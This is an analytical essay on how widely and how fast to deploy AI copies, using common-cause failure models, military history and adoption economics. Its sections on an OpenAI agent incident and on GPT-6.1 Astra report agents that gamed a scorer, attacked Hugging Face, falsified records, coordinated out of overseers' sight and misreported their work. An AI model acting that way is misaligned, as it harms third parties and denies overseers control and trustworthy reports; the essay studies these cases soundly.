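The most worrying failures of an AI checker come from the model, which every copy shares, so β could be much higher than for pumps. But the copies will all fail on the same day only if something triggers the shared fault in all of them that day. The F-22 jets mentioned earlier all lost their computers when they crossed the date line together. The checker that misreads one way of writing "weekly" has that fault in every shop, but only about 100 prescriptions a day are written that way.

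The beta-factor model allows only single failures or the failure of the whole group, so PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a manual for reliability software, lists it as the most basic option. The alpha-factor model instead gives separate probabilities to exactly two parts failing together, exactly three, and so on. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants mostly use this model or a related one.

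The richer model suits a group of four pumps with decades of records. For 10,000 copies of a new checker, it would require thousands of probabilities that nobody has the data to estimate. The beta-factor model is cruder, but to use it, the managers have to state how much of the risk they think is shared.

### When repairs can't keep up

The managers need to know β as well as the average, because the harm a breakdown does depends on how many others happen at the same time. If one shop's checker fails, the chain can send a relief pharmacist or direct customers to the next shop. But if every checker fails, there aren't enough relief pharmacists and the next shop has the same problem.

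Suppose the chain employs 20 relief pharmacists, each of whom can cover one shop for a day. If breakdowns are independent, more than 20 shops need help on only about one day in 600, and the chain should expect about one shop-day without cover a year. If β is one tenth, a shared failure happens only once in decades, but it leaves 9,980 shops without cover that day, which averages about 364 shop-days a year. The average number of breakdowns is the same in both cases, but over 300 times as many go without cover when failures are shared.

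Hiring more relief staff barely changes this. Doubling their number to 40 would cover nearly all the independent breakdowns but reduce the shortfall on the worst day only from 9,980 shops to 9,960. If each repair also needed a technician's visit and the chain could manage 20 visits a day, the last shop would wait 500 days.

A fault shared by every copy can be repaired in all of them at once. If a bad update caused the breakdown, one corrected update may restore every shop by the evening, whereas 10,000 worn-out disks would each have to be replaced. This makes the 500 days a poor guide to most AI failures. But if the checkers have been approving wrong doses, an update won't help the patients who have already taken them. The chain has to telephone every patient affected, and the hospitals may have to treat many of them in the same week.

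### Whether people fail together too

Scharre thinks that human variety protects armies from failures on this scale. People make mistakes, and one mistake can kill many, but he considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make exactly the same one. In beta-factor terms, he is claiming that β is close to zero for people.

This is plausible for slips, such as when a tired pharmacist misreads a label that her colleague across town reads correctly. It is less plausible for mistakes that people learn. If the chain prints the wrong maximum dose in its handbook, every pharmacist who follows the handbook will make the same error, and those who follow it most carefully will make it most often.

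Scharre's own account of the Patriot air-defence system gives reason for doubt. The Patriot fires missiles at incoming aircraft and missiles, and during the 2003 invasion of Iraq it shot down two friendly aircraft. Scharre draws on a report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and on work by Army researchers.

On 24 March, a Patriot battery wrongly classified a British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile. A separate system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves should have corrected the mistake, but it performed very poorly. Many training exercises had revealed this weakness, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The battery needed a person's approval to fire, but the operator accepted its classification and approved the shot, which killed the jet's crew.

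Scharre describes the automatic identification, the signal from the aircraft and the human operator as three independent systems that all failed, but the operator does not look very independent. An internal Army investigation criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question", and Army researchers described an uncritical trust in automation. If operators at other batteries had learned to trust the system in the same way, many of them would probably have approved the same shot.

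After the first shooting, the Army kept its Patriots on standby so that they couldn't fire automatically. On 2 April, a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of radar interference. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready. Because it was set to fire automatically, it launched at once. Its missile hit an American F/A-18 fighter and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why the missile had followed that aircraft.

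The two accidents were therefore not exact repeats. Poor identification was a weakness of the Patriot system, presumably shared by all 60 batteries, but the second accident also required a false radar track and a confusing choice of settings. Neither weakness made all the batteries fire at once. Accidents were likely because there were so many opportunities for them. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so if each one had passed each battery once, there would have been almost 2.5 million encounters. The task force put the number of possible observations in the millions and noted that, with so many, even very unlikely failures could lead to deaths. Two mistakes would be less than one per million encounters, but they were also two of the 11 times Patriots engaged a target.

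An episode from 1983 supports Scharre better. A Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles, and the rules required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack to his superiors. He judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov made a difference by breaking the rules, since following them would have meant passing the computer's error on.

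People therefore also have a β above zero, and training and procedures can raise it. Shared training can also spread a correction, as when the Patriot crews' training was changed to include such scenarios. In the pharmacy, the estimate that pharmacists catch nine in ten of the checker's mistakes is safest if their misses are scattered. If they all learn to trust the checker on unusual abbreviations, they may miss every misread "weekly" even while catching almost all of its other mistakes.

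### Copies that communicate

So far, copies have failed together because they had the same fault or received the same bad update. In an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, the copies also influenced one another. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

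For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

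METR inferred the motive from the agents' written reasoning and messages. Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, a defect that ExploitGym estimates affects 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. These agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task but expected it to help the other agents.

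Much of this is consistent with a common cause. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. The agents concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would examine their records for cheating, but the scorer in OpenAI's version did not. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answers and could have submitted them, but hundreds spent days trying to fool the nonexistent check.

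The copies also came up with the same ideas separately. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July. By 8 July new agents had started another, and about five hours later an agent unaware of that board founded the one that most of them came to use. Deleting the messages removed what the agents had told each other, but the new copies also had the tendency to look for a channel.

The beta-factor model cannot account for how participation then spread among the agents. On the morning of 11 July, one agent reported a first success against Hugging Face, and another repeated it and posted the result. Participation then rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board at the time, although some may have taken part only briefly. Agents divided up the work, and a few assigned jobs to the others.

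Some behaviour spread less widely. METR found that only about 7 per cent of the agents had used a shared tool for falsifying parts of their own records. Copies of a model can also respond differently to the same message. In a discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, on the LessWrong forum, a reader asked for the name of an agent that had refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious.

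Scharre's ceiling on the damage may also be too low when copies can cooperate, because he adds up what each system could do by itself. METR judged that the agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others.

The evidence has weaknesses. METR examined about 1,300 long transcripts, mostly with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. It warned that its analysis probably contained errors. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details, terms that another reader on LessWrong criticised as extremely restrictive. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in its report.

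The circumstances were also unusual. The main model was an especially persistent one that OpenAI did not intend to release, the tasks involved hacking, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally restrict GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking. Even so, most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the board. Nobody ran the same agents without a channel, so the investigators can't say how many would have attacked Hugging Face on their own.

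A pharmacy checker could pass a mistake to other copies, even though it has no reason to attack anyone. Suppose the copies keep shared notes on unusual abbreviations. If one checker misreads an abbreviation for "weekly" and saves its reading, the others could start using it, and every shop would then have the same fault.

As an illustration, let R be the average number of other copies to which each failing copy passes its failure before someone intervenes. If R is below 1, one original failure leads to

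1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

failures in total. That makes two if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9, so the chain's nine ordinary failures a day would become 90. If R is above 1, a failure may spread until there are few working copies left for it to reach. With R at 1.1 and transmission at random, about 18 per cent of original failures would start a large outbreak, which would typically affect around 1,760 of the 10,000 shops. Nine original failures a day would give the chain a better than four-in-five chance of starting such an outbreak on the first day.

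In the beta-factor model, doubling the number of shops doubles the number of failures on the worst day but doesn't make such days more frequent. If failures can spread, doubling the number of shops also doubles the number of daily failures that could start an outbreak.

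## Counting what is lost by waiting

A small start limits the damage that a bad checker can do, but pharmacists in the shops without it keep making mistakes that it might have prevented. At the 1 per cent error rate mentioned earlier, the chain's pharmacists make about 10,000 mistakes a day. As an illustration, suppose that a checker in every shop would prevent half of these mistakes but add 10 a day if it is the good checker from the first section, or 910 if it is the bad one. If it is good, a week's trial in 100 shops would leave about 35,000 avoidable mistakes in the other 9,900.

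If the checker is bad, the delay still exposes patients to about 28,000 more mistakes, because even a bad checker prevents far more mistakes than it makes. The managers would install the checker whether it was good or bad, so the trial can't change their decision and patients gain nothing from waiting. A trial is useful only if some possible result would change the managers' decision. Here, that requires the bad checker's mistakes to be at least five and a half times as harmful as the ones it prevents. They might well be, since taking a weekly medicine every day can kill a patient.

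### Learning from use

OpenAI argues that early release provides safety lessons as well as benefits. Under what it calls iterative deployment, the company releases a series of gradually more capable systems and learns from each one how to make the next safer. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025, the company learns how its systems fail and how people misuse them, while society gets the benefits and time to adapt. OpenAI writes that it held back GPT-2 at first because it expected human-level AI to arrive in one jump and thought it could only practise for that by treating weak systems with outsized caution. It now expects many smaller steps and regards experience with the current system as the best preparation for the next.

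The argument about adaptation is a good argument against long secrecy. If a developer keeps its models to itself for two years and then releases the latest, schools and employers face a much larger change at once. But the argument supports releasing capabilities in small steps, not necessarily deploying each new model widely from the first day. People who adapt to a system also come to depend on it, which makes the system harder to withdraw.

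Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the post subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The limits of testing support his worry, because a checker that makes 1,000 mistakes a day can complete 3,000 test checks without making one. A company that holds systems back only when it has proof of danger will release many with rare faults.

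By July 2026, OpenAI was describing a more guarded practice in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company had given a limited number of its staff a model built to work alone for long periods. The model got around restrictions at which earlier models had stopped, and the existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and added a monitor that follows a whole course of work instead of judging single actions. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity.

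OpenAI presents the episode as support for iterative deployment. It is good evidence that using a system reveals faults that tests miss, though the account comes from the company itself and includes no failure rates. It does little to support wide deployment, because a small, closely watched group was enough to find the faults. OpenAI itself says it could find and fix them because the deployment was limited and monitored. In 2025, it had mentioned restricting models to trusted users as only a future possibility.

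### The value of deciding later

Option value is what it is worth to be able to decide after learning more instead of deciding now. For example, suppose a system is sound with probability 0.9 and then yields a benefit of 1 in each of ten periods. If it is unsound, deploying it fully causes a single loss of 100. Deploying it everywhere at once is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1,

so a manager who had to choose today between everything and nothing would choose nothing. Now suppose she can first run the system at 1 per cent of full scale for one period, and that this reveals whether it is sound. The trial earns 0.01 if the system is sound and loses 1 if it is not. She then deploys a sound system for the remaining nine periods and scraps an unsound one:

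(0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 1) + 0.9 × 9 ≈ 8.

The system is the same in both calculations. The plan is worth 8 instead of nothing because she can stop after losing 1 instead of 100.

An imperfect trial can still be worth running. If it catches an unsound system with probability c, and she deploys whatever passes, the plan is worth about 10c − 2, so it breaks even when the trial catches about one unsound system in five. If it catches fewer, a clean trial is too weak as evidence to justify switching the system on.

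The same example shows when waiting is a mistake. Each extra period of trial loses 0.89 in benefits, so a nine-period trial would leave a plan worth less than 1. If the chance of a fault were below about 1 per cent instead of 10, even a perfect one-period trial would lose more than it saved.

The value of waiting also depends heavily on whether the harm comes all at once or builds up over time. Suppose an unsound system causes a loss of 10 in each period instead of 100 at once, and full use reveals the fault after the first period. Deploying everywhere immediately is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, almost as much as the plan with the perfect trial. Economists who have modelled how fast society should adopt AI disagree largely because they make different assumptions about these points.

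### Why economists disagree about speed

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) argues for going slowly. In its model, a planner weighs everyone's gains and losses and decides when each sector of the economy should switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses, and the damage grows with its capability. If disaster strikes, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. The paper's example is secondary schools, which may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that students learn less with them.

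The planner learns about the danger only as time passes. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, however many sectors have switched. A sector should therefore switch once its extra output this year exceeds the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance of being stuck, times the lifetime loss from being stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50 per cent chance of being stuck. At the start, a sector that switches therefore has a 1 in 200 chance per year of being stuck in a disaster.

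With damage between one and five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Faster growth slows adoption because it increases the possible damage and makes the long-run benefits so large that a few years' delay hardly reduces them. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, faster growth speeds up adoption.

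These waiting times depend heavily on how productive the new technology is at first. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it starts out no better than the old one. With the slower growth rate, their formula then gives a wait of about 18 years even for the safest sector. If the new technology were 50 per cent more productive from the beginning, the safest sector would switch at once and the last one after about 29 years. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting their results.

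Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover harm only by using AI. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. If a tenth of the economy uses a harmful system, the planner has a one-in-ten chance of finding out in that period. Gans calls learning that needs only time "lab learning".

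As an illustration, let AI bring a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 4, and let the second period count for 0.9 of the first. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt only if the chance of harm were below 25 per cent. If she can learn from use and reverse the decision, she should adopt everywhere at once even when that chance is as high as 39 per cent, because she risks one bad period to find out whether the next will be good. (The 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign where its general threshold needs a plus. The figure of 39 per cent follows from its formula for the payoff.)

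If she can't reverse adoption, she should adopt in only part of the economy at first. With a 20 per cent chance of harm, she should begin with about 69 per cent of it, although without learning she would have adopted everywhere. With a 28 per cent chance she should begin with about 42 per cent, although without learning she would not have adopted at all. Gans summarises how the ability to learn changes adoption in the first period:

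| How people learn of harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| Without use | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

An optimist here is a planner who would adopt even if she could learn nothing, and a pessimist is one who would not.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines testing on a limited group of users before general release. It quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who believes the only appropriate way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". In the paper's model, a release can be reversed, and its harm to outsiders grows with the number of users. The chance that a test gives an informative result rises steeply with the first testers and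 more slowly after that. It is (m/κ)^α, where m is the number of testers, κ is the number that makes an informative result certain, and α is less than 1.

When α is one half, a test on 1 per cent of the population has a one-in-ten chance of being informative, even if κ is the whole population. In Gans's model, using a harmful system at that scale has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of revealing the harm. In the ten-period example, the 1 per cent test would be worth about 0.7, provided the manager leaves the system off if she learns nothing. Testing on a fifth of the users would be worth about 1.8.

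Guerreiro and his co-authors find that society should release a system to everyone immediately if the uncertainty about its harm to outsiders is low enough, and test it first if the uncertainty is higher. A developer left to itself will test on too many people and release some systems that should be withdrawn, because it bears only part of the harm and is assumed to be more optimistic than the public. A tax on the harm doesn't fully correct this, since an optimistic developer expects to pay little. They therefore propose that a regulator first decide whether a system needs a limited test, and then use the results to approve or reject general release. When they first presented the paper, many people thought it implausible that a firm would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. The paper now cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example.

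These models differ most clearly in how much they assume a small deployment reveals. If time or laboratory work reveals the harm, early users face danger without teaching anyone anything. If a small group of users is enough to reveal it, a trial provides most of the information at little risk. Wide early use is the best way to learn only if small trials reveal very little and people can still undo the harm after discovering it.

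None of the three papers measures how quickly harm shows up as use grows, and the speed surely differs by type of harm. For the pharmacy's common errors, a trial in 100 shops can distinguish a good checker from a bad one within a week. For a fatal error that happens once in 100 million prescriptions, doing so would take most of a year even if the whole chain used the checker. Social effects may not appear in a small trial, however long it runs. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

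Education shows why the two sides are closer than their main results suggest. Gans argues that a laboratory can't show how students will behave once everyone has the technology, while Acemoglu and Lensman worry that schools won't be able to give it up. They can both be right, in which case people would learn of the harm only through use and could not reverse adoption. Under those conditions, a planner in Gans's model who is neither very confident nor very worried would start with some schools. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that learning from early adoption could justify experiments in a few sectors. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans favours small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

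### Rivals who will not wait

These calculations all assume that the decision-maker controls how widely people use the technology, but a company with competitors doesn't. If a rival will deploy a similar system anyway, a company that holds back may lose customers without preventing the harm. For governments, the same argument concerns national power. OpenAI warned in its 2025 post that authoritarian states could pull ahead of democracies if they use advanced AI more effectively.

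The argument is strongest for harm that any single release would cause for everyone, such as making a dangerous technique public. It is weaker for harm that grows with the number of copies. If a rival chain installs a bad checker, its patients suffer, but the first chain would still harm more patients by installing one too.

Competition can also push companies to move faster than is good for society. Suppose a company bears only a tenth of the harm in the example with ten periods. Full deployment at once, a net loss of 1 for society, is worth 8 to the company, and the perfect trial is worth 8.1. The company will skip the trial if being first is worth more than 0.1 to it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms that ignore part of the damage also adopt too early.

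But a rival's early start can help those who wait. If two chains buy the same checker, the second can learn from the first one's mistakes, as long as they become known. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper on national AI strategy, argues that later adopters can overtake early ones by learning from them, copying what worked, using more mature technology and avoiding the debts that the leader took on to get there first. He compares developing advanced AI to a sprint and using it to a marathon, won by whoever accumulates the most benefit after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption.

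Jackson supports this with a graph of two imaginary competitors. The latecomer gets the same benefits as the leader but has 5 per cent lower costs from AI accidents and disruption, and eventually it pulls ahead. He chose these figures for illustration rather than estimating them from data. Otherwise he relies mainly on analogies with other technologies, business supply chains, civil defence and preparations against terrorism. He also cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI reported mature governance of autonomous agents. That suggests many early adopters could manage their risks better, but not that careful latecomers overtake them.

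The result also depends on accidents being very expensive. Suppose AI brings each competitor benefits of 100 a year, and accidents cost the leader 95 and the latecomer 5 per cent less. The leader keeps 5 a year and the latecomer keeps 9.75. A latecomer who starts five years behind catches up a little over ten years after the leader began. If accidents cost the leader only 20 a year, the leader keeps 80 and the latecomer 81, and catching up takes about 400 years. Jackson describes the costs of AI incidents so far as relatively modest.

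## Deciding how much to commit and how much to hold in reserve

Managers who have decided not to wait must still choose how many shops get the checker and how many installations stay switched off. Armies have long faced a similar choice, and their doctrine gives commanders seemingly conflicting advice to concentrate everything at the decisive point but also keep something back. Simple mathematics shows when each is right.

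### Mass and reserves in military doctrine

In Book 3 of *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz wrote that the best strategy is to be very strong, first in general and then at the decisive point. He accepted that a commander should hold back fresh troops during a battle, to prolong the fight and to meet surprises. He was much more doubtful about keeping part of an army out of a whole campaign. Large movements take days and are hard to hide, so there are fewer surprises to guard against, and he expected the main decision to come early. He thought it absurd to hold a reserve for use after that decision.

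He was equally strict about economy of force, by which he meant that no troops should stand idle while the enemy fights. He thought leaving them idle was worse than using them badly. American doctrine now uses the phrase in the sense given earlier, of accepting risk in some places to be stronger in others.

American doctrine also favours reserves more. The U.S. Army's operations manual treats them as a hedge, and its 2001 tactics manual says that in an attack the reserve may be a small fraction of the force if the situation is fairly clear and the enemy's capabilities are limited. If the situation is vague, the reserve may at first contain most of the commander's combat power. An article from Armchair General, a popular military history outlet, applies the same rule to defence, where a commander who knows more about the enemy can keep a smaller reserve. It also advises commanders to decide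 in advance which events will lead them to commit the reserve, because troops need time to arrive.

The enemy also has reserves, and according to the Dupuy Institute, a military research organisation, the side that commits its last reserves first gives up the initiative, probably for good.

This advice mostly concerns uncertainty about the enemy, since a commander usually has a fair idea of what his own rifles and tanks can do. The pharmacy chain knows its customers well but has doubts about the checker, so its managers need to know how the case for mass changes when the equipment may not work.

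### Lanchester's square law

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, put the case for mass into mathematical form in 1914. Suppose A units fight B opponents of equal quality, and every unit can aim at any opponent. Each side then loses units at a rate proportional to the number of opponents shooting at it:

dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA,

where k is the rate at which one unit knocks out opponents. If we multiply the equation for A by A and the equation for B by B, both right-hand sides become −kAB. A² and B² therefore fall at the same speed, and the difference between them never changes:

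A² − B² = constant.

If 100 units meet 80 opponents, the constant is 100² − 80² = 3,600. When the last opponent has gone, A² is 3,600, so 60 units are left. If the commander instead sends 50 units first and the other 50 later, all 100 are lost. The opponents destroy the first batch and have √(80² − 50²), or about 62, left. They then destroy the second batch and have √(3,900 − 2,500), or about 37, left.

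In this model, a larger side benefits twice from its numbers if fire is aimed, because it fires more shots and the enemy must hit more men to defeat it. Clausewitz considered 1,000 men exchanging fire with 500, and supposed that shots at the larger body would hit twice as often because its men stand closer together. Each side then loses the same number, say 200. If the side with 500 had kept another 500 men out of range, it would have 800 left, the same as the enemy, but 500 of its men would be fresh.

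Clausewitz assumed that the two sides always lose men at the same rate. A hundred units would then beat 80 with 20 left, whether they arrived together or in two batches, so holding half of them back would do no harm. Evidence from real battles has not settled which model is better. In 1954, J. H. Engel showed that the square law fitted American losses on Iwo Jima well, but later studies of other battles often found a poor fit.

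For AI systems, the square law matters only where copies wear down an opponent's numbers, as drones might. The pharmacy's checkers have no opponent, so if the checker works, 10,000 copies bring roughly 10,000 times the benefit of one. A chain that installs half of them first loses only the benefit that the other half would have brought in the meantime.

### Unreliable units and unreliable types

In Lanchester's model, every unit works. Suppose instead that each of the 100 units has an 80 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. About 80 will work against 80 opponents, so the battle becomes a toss-up. The commander can solve this by sending 125 units. About 100 will work, and she will win with about 60 left. The chance that fewer than 80 work is negligible.

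Now suppose that the units are identical and there is an 80 per cent chance that the design works. The average is again 80 working units in 100, but either all 100 work or none do. If the commander sends 125 instead, the chance of defeat is still 20 per cent, and a defeat loses 25 more units.

She does better to find out first. Suppose that she sends five units ahead and that they reveal whether the design works. If it does, the enemy still destroys those five, and the other 95 win with about 51 left instead of 60. If it doesn't, she keeps the 95 at home. On average she ends up with

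0.8 × 51 + 0.2 × 95 ≈ 60 units,

compared with 0.8 × 60 = 48 if she sends all 100 at once.

The advance party has to be small because it fights separately from the rest of the force. If it contains 24 or more units, too few remain to win even if the design is sound. But it has to be large enough to reveal any fault in the design. Sending it also warns the enemy that a new weapon exists.

### British tanks in 1916 and 1917

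The first British tanks had both kinds of problem. The army first used them on 15 September 1916, during the Battle of the Somme, near Flers and Courcelette. In the count that many histories repeat, it had 49 tanks for the attack, and 32 reached their starting points. Nine of these broke down and five got stuck. Another nine fell behind the infantry but helped clear trenches, and only nine went ahead of the infantry as planned.

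Ernest Swinton, an officer who had helped create the tank, had warned against this in February 1916. He wanted the army to keep tanks secret until it had enough for one large attack, instead of using them in small numbers as they arrived from the factory. Douglas Haig, the British commander in France, did not wait because he wanted any help available on the Somme. Winston Churchill, an early supporter of the tank, later complained that Haig had wasted the surprise on a few experimental machines with barely trained crews.

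Haig's defenders reply that nobody could have discovered all the tank's faults on a training ground. The wheeled tail, meant to help with steering, proved nearly useless in action, and the builders dropped it. The Mark IV, which reached the front in the summer of 1917, had thicker armour and carried its fuel tank outside at the back instead of inside with the crew. Haig also saw enough promise in the 1916 attack to request 1,000 more tanks within days.

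The Germans also learned from the tanks' early use, though not always correctly. In April 1917 they captured British tanks at Bullecourt and found that armour-piercing bullets could penetrate them. These were older, thinly armoured tanks, and the same bullets worked much less well against the Mark IV.

On 20 November 1917, the British attacked near Cambrai with 476 tanks, including 378 fighting tanks. They advanced up to five miles in a day, which was extraordinary for that war. By evening they had lost the use of 179 tanks. Enemy fire had stopped 65, while 71 had broken down and 43 were stuck. The British had sent in nearly all their tanks on the first day and had few fresh ones to continue the attack. A German counterattack ten days later took back much of the ground.

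Breakdowns and bad ground stopped 31 of the 49 tanks (63 per cent) in 1916. At Cambrai they stopped 114, or about 30 per cent if all of these were fighting tanks. Using more tanks could make up for such losses but not for thin armour, because every new tank would have had it too.

Cambrai doesn't prove that Swinton was right. The British had many more tanks there, but they also had a better design, firmer ground and artillery that opened fire without the usual days of warning. Nobody can say how much each contributed, or how good the Mark IV would have been if no tank had fought before it. Whether Swinton was right also depends on what the 1916 attack was for. Forty-nine tanks were too few for a decisive blow, but they were enough for a trial that risked only about a tenth as many tanks as Cambrai.

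### A reserve of a different kind

If a type of weapon has a hidden fault, spare copies of it are useless. The United States keeps a reserve of nuclear warheads that avoids this problem. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that the American military had about 1,770 warheads deployed and 1,930 in reserve. Part of the reserve guards against political change, and part guards against a fault in a deployed type.

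In the 1960s, engineers found that a safety device in the W47, a warhead for early submarine-launched missiles, could stick and keep the warhead from exploding. By some accounts, as many as three-quarters of one version's warheads would have failed.

A 2013 Pentagon report on nuclear strategy explained how the military should use its reserve warheads if any one type failed. Where possible, the military would first substitute a different warhead that fits the same kind of missile. The land-based Minuteman missile, for example, can carry either the W78 or the W87, and the submarine-launched Trident can carry the W76 or the W88. If there were too few substitutes, the military would put more warheads on another part of the force, such as submarines in place of land-based missiles.

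A substitute warhead may have a hidden fault of its own. Both types are probably more likely to fail together than if their faults were independent, because the same few laboratories design them and use similar methods to check them. The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992, so the laboratories also can't settle doubts by detonating a warhead.

This kind of reserve is expensive because it requires maintaining a second design that may never be needed. The pharmacy's equivalent would be a second checker built on a different model, or enough pharmacists who can still do the work unaided.

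### Sizing a commitment with the Kelly rule

John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, published a rule in 1956 that turns confidence into a share to commit. He considered a gambler who bets again and again and wants his money to grow as fast as possible in the long run. Each time, the gambler stakes a share f of his money. With probability p he wins b times the stake, and otherwise he loses the stake. A win multiplies his money by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so its average growth per bet, on a logarithmic scale, is

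p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is greatest where its slope is zero, which happens when pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Solving for f gives the Kelly rule:

f = p − (1 − p)/b.

In the pharmacy example, suppose each year's checker is a new product. Shops with a sound one increase their business by half, shops with a bad one lose all of it, and the chain reinvests what it earns. Then b is 0.5. If the managers are 90 per cent confident in the checker, they should commit 0.9 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.7, or 70 per cent, of the business. If they are 80 per cent confident, they should commit 40 per cent, and if they are two-thirds confident, they should commit nothing.

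The commitment falls so fast because doubt counts against it twice. It makes the gain less likely and the loss more likely, and here the loss is twice as large as the gain. The managers therefore pay heavily for overconfidence:

| True chance that the checker is sound | Best share to commit | Yearly growth at the best share | Yearly growth if the chain commits 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 16% | 16% |
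| 80% | 40% | 4.5% | about zero |
| 70% | 10% | 0.3% | −14% |

Committing too little does less harm than committing too much. If the true chance is 90 per cent and the managers commit only 40 per cent, the business still grows by 12 per cent a year. Many gamblers and investors therefore stake half of what the rule recommends. If the managers did the same, they would commit 35 per cent, and the business would grow by about 11 per cent a year if the true chance was 90 per cent and 4.4 per cent if it was 80.

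The rule makes assumptions that often fail for AI. It assumes that successive bets are independent, but if the chain keeps the same checker, a fault from last year will still be there this year. If the first year reveals whether the checker is sound, the chain should then commit nearly everything or nothing. The rule also leaves out the value of what a commitment teaches, so the managers can't use it to see that a week's trial in 100 shops would answer the question for less money.

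Losses may also exceed the stake, because a death in one shop can drive customers away from shops that never had the checker. If each committed shop that fails costs the chain twice that shop's business, the formula becomes f = p/2 − (1 − p)/b, and the share of shops to commit at 90 per cent confidence drops from 70 to 25 per cent.

The economist Paul Samuelson also disputed the aim of fastest long-run growth, arguing that people may reasonably want something else. A company that cared only about its average gain from a single bet would commit everything at 80 per cent confidence, because each pound staked gains 20 pence on average. A company that would go bankrupt after one bad year might commit less than the Kelly formula gives. In any case, the stake in the formula covers only business that the chain can afford to lose, and should not include patients' lives.

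### OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

Under the Kelly rule, a developer should commit nothing unless the probability of success is greater than 1/(1 + b), where b is the gain from success as a fraction of the amount at risk. That threshold is 67 per cent if success would increase the business by half, and 91 per cent if it would add only a tenth. A developer that already sells a good model therefore needs much more confidence to replace it with a slightly better one than to release its first model.

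OpenAI was in roughly this position in September 2026. It had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, early that month and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan. According to Mint's summary of that report, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission. It also used external tools when this was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

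The same model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted limits while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent has to get past some obstacles to be of much use, but if it never stops, it will eventually get past one that somebody put there on purpose.

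These faults apparently came from the model itself, so every copy would have them. If OpenAI had released the model to half of its customers, it would have had about half as many incidents, but each customer who used the model would have faced the same risk. A small release would have helped find unknown faults, but the company's tests had already found these. Waiting also had relatively little downside for the company, because customers could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

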